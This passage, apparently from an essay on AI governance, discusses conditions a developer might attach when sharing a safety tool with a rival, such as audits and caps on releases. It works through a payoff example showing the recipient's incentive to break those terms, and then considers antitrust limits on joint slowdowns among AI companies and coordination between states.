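The audit and the cap on releases work only if used together, because each limits one kind of risk-taking and leaves the other open. The cap on yearly danger works alone, but someone would have to estimate that danger, which is much harder than counting releases. Like Gan's cap on the hazard, it also lets the recipient use a better tool to move faster. A limit on capability would avoid this, though the recipient could still release permitted systems more often.

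The recipient would probably agree to such terms, but it might not keep them. On the earlier figures, the developer gains 5 from each release and loses 100 in a disaster. Ten releases at a 2% risk of disaster are worth 30 to it, and ten at a 1% risk are worth 40, so it is better off accepting the tool with the conditions. But twenty releases at a 1% risk are worth 80, so it can gain another 40 by breaking the terms, and the giver can't take the tool back. The conditions therefore need an inspector who stays after the transfer and a penalty larger than 40.

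Antitrust law is also an obstacle for American companies. Agreements between competitors about safety methods are easier to defend in court than agreements about how fast to build, since a joint slowdown can look like a cartel. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration suspects them of trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

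Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests. Gan thinks the law should distinguish standards for safety and pace from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies can thus share a tool, and perhaps audit its use, with much less legal risk than if they agreed on a limit to stop recipients from using it to develop AI faster. States bargaining with each other face no antitrust law, but they have no court to enforce the limit and would have to rely on threats, such as the laggard's threat to resume racing.
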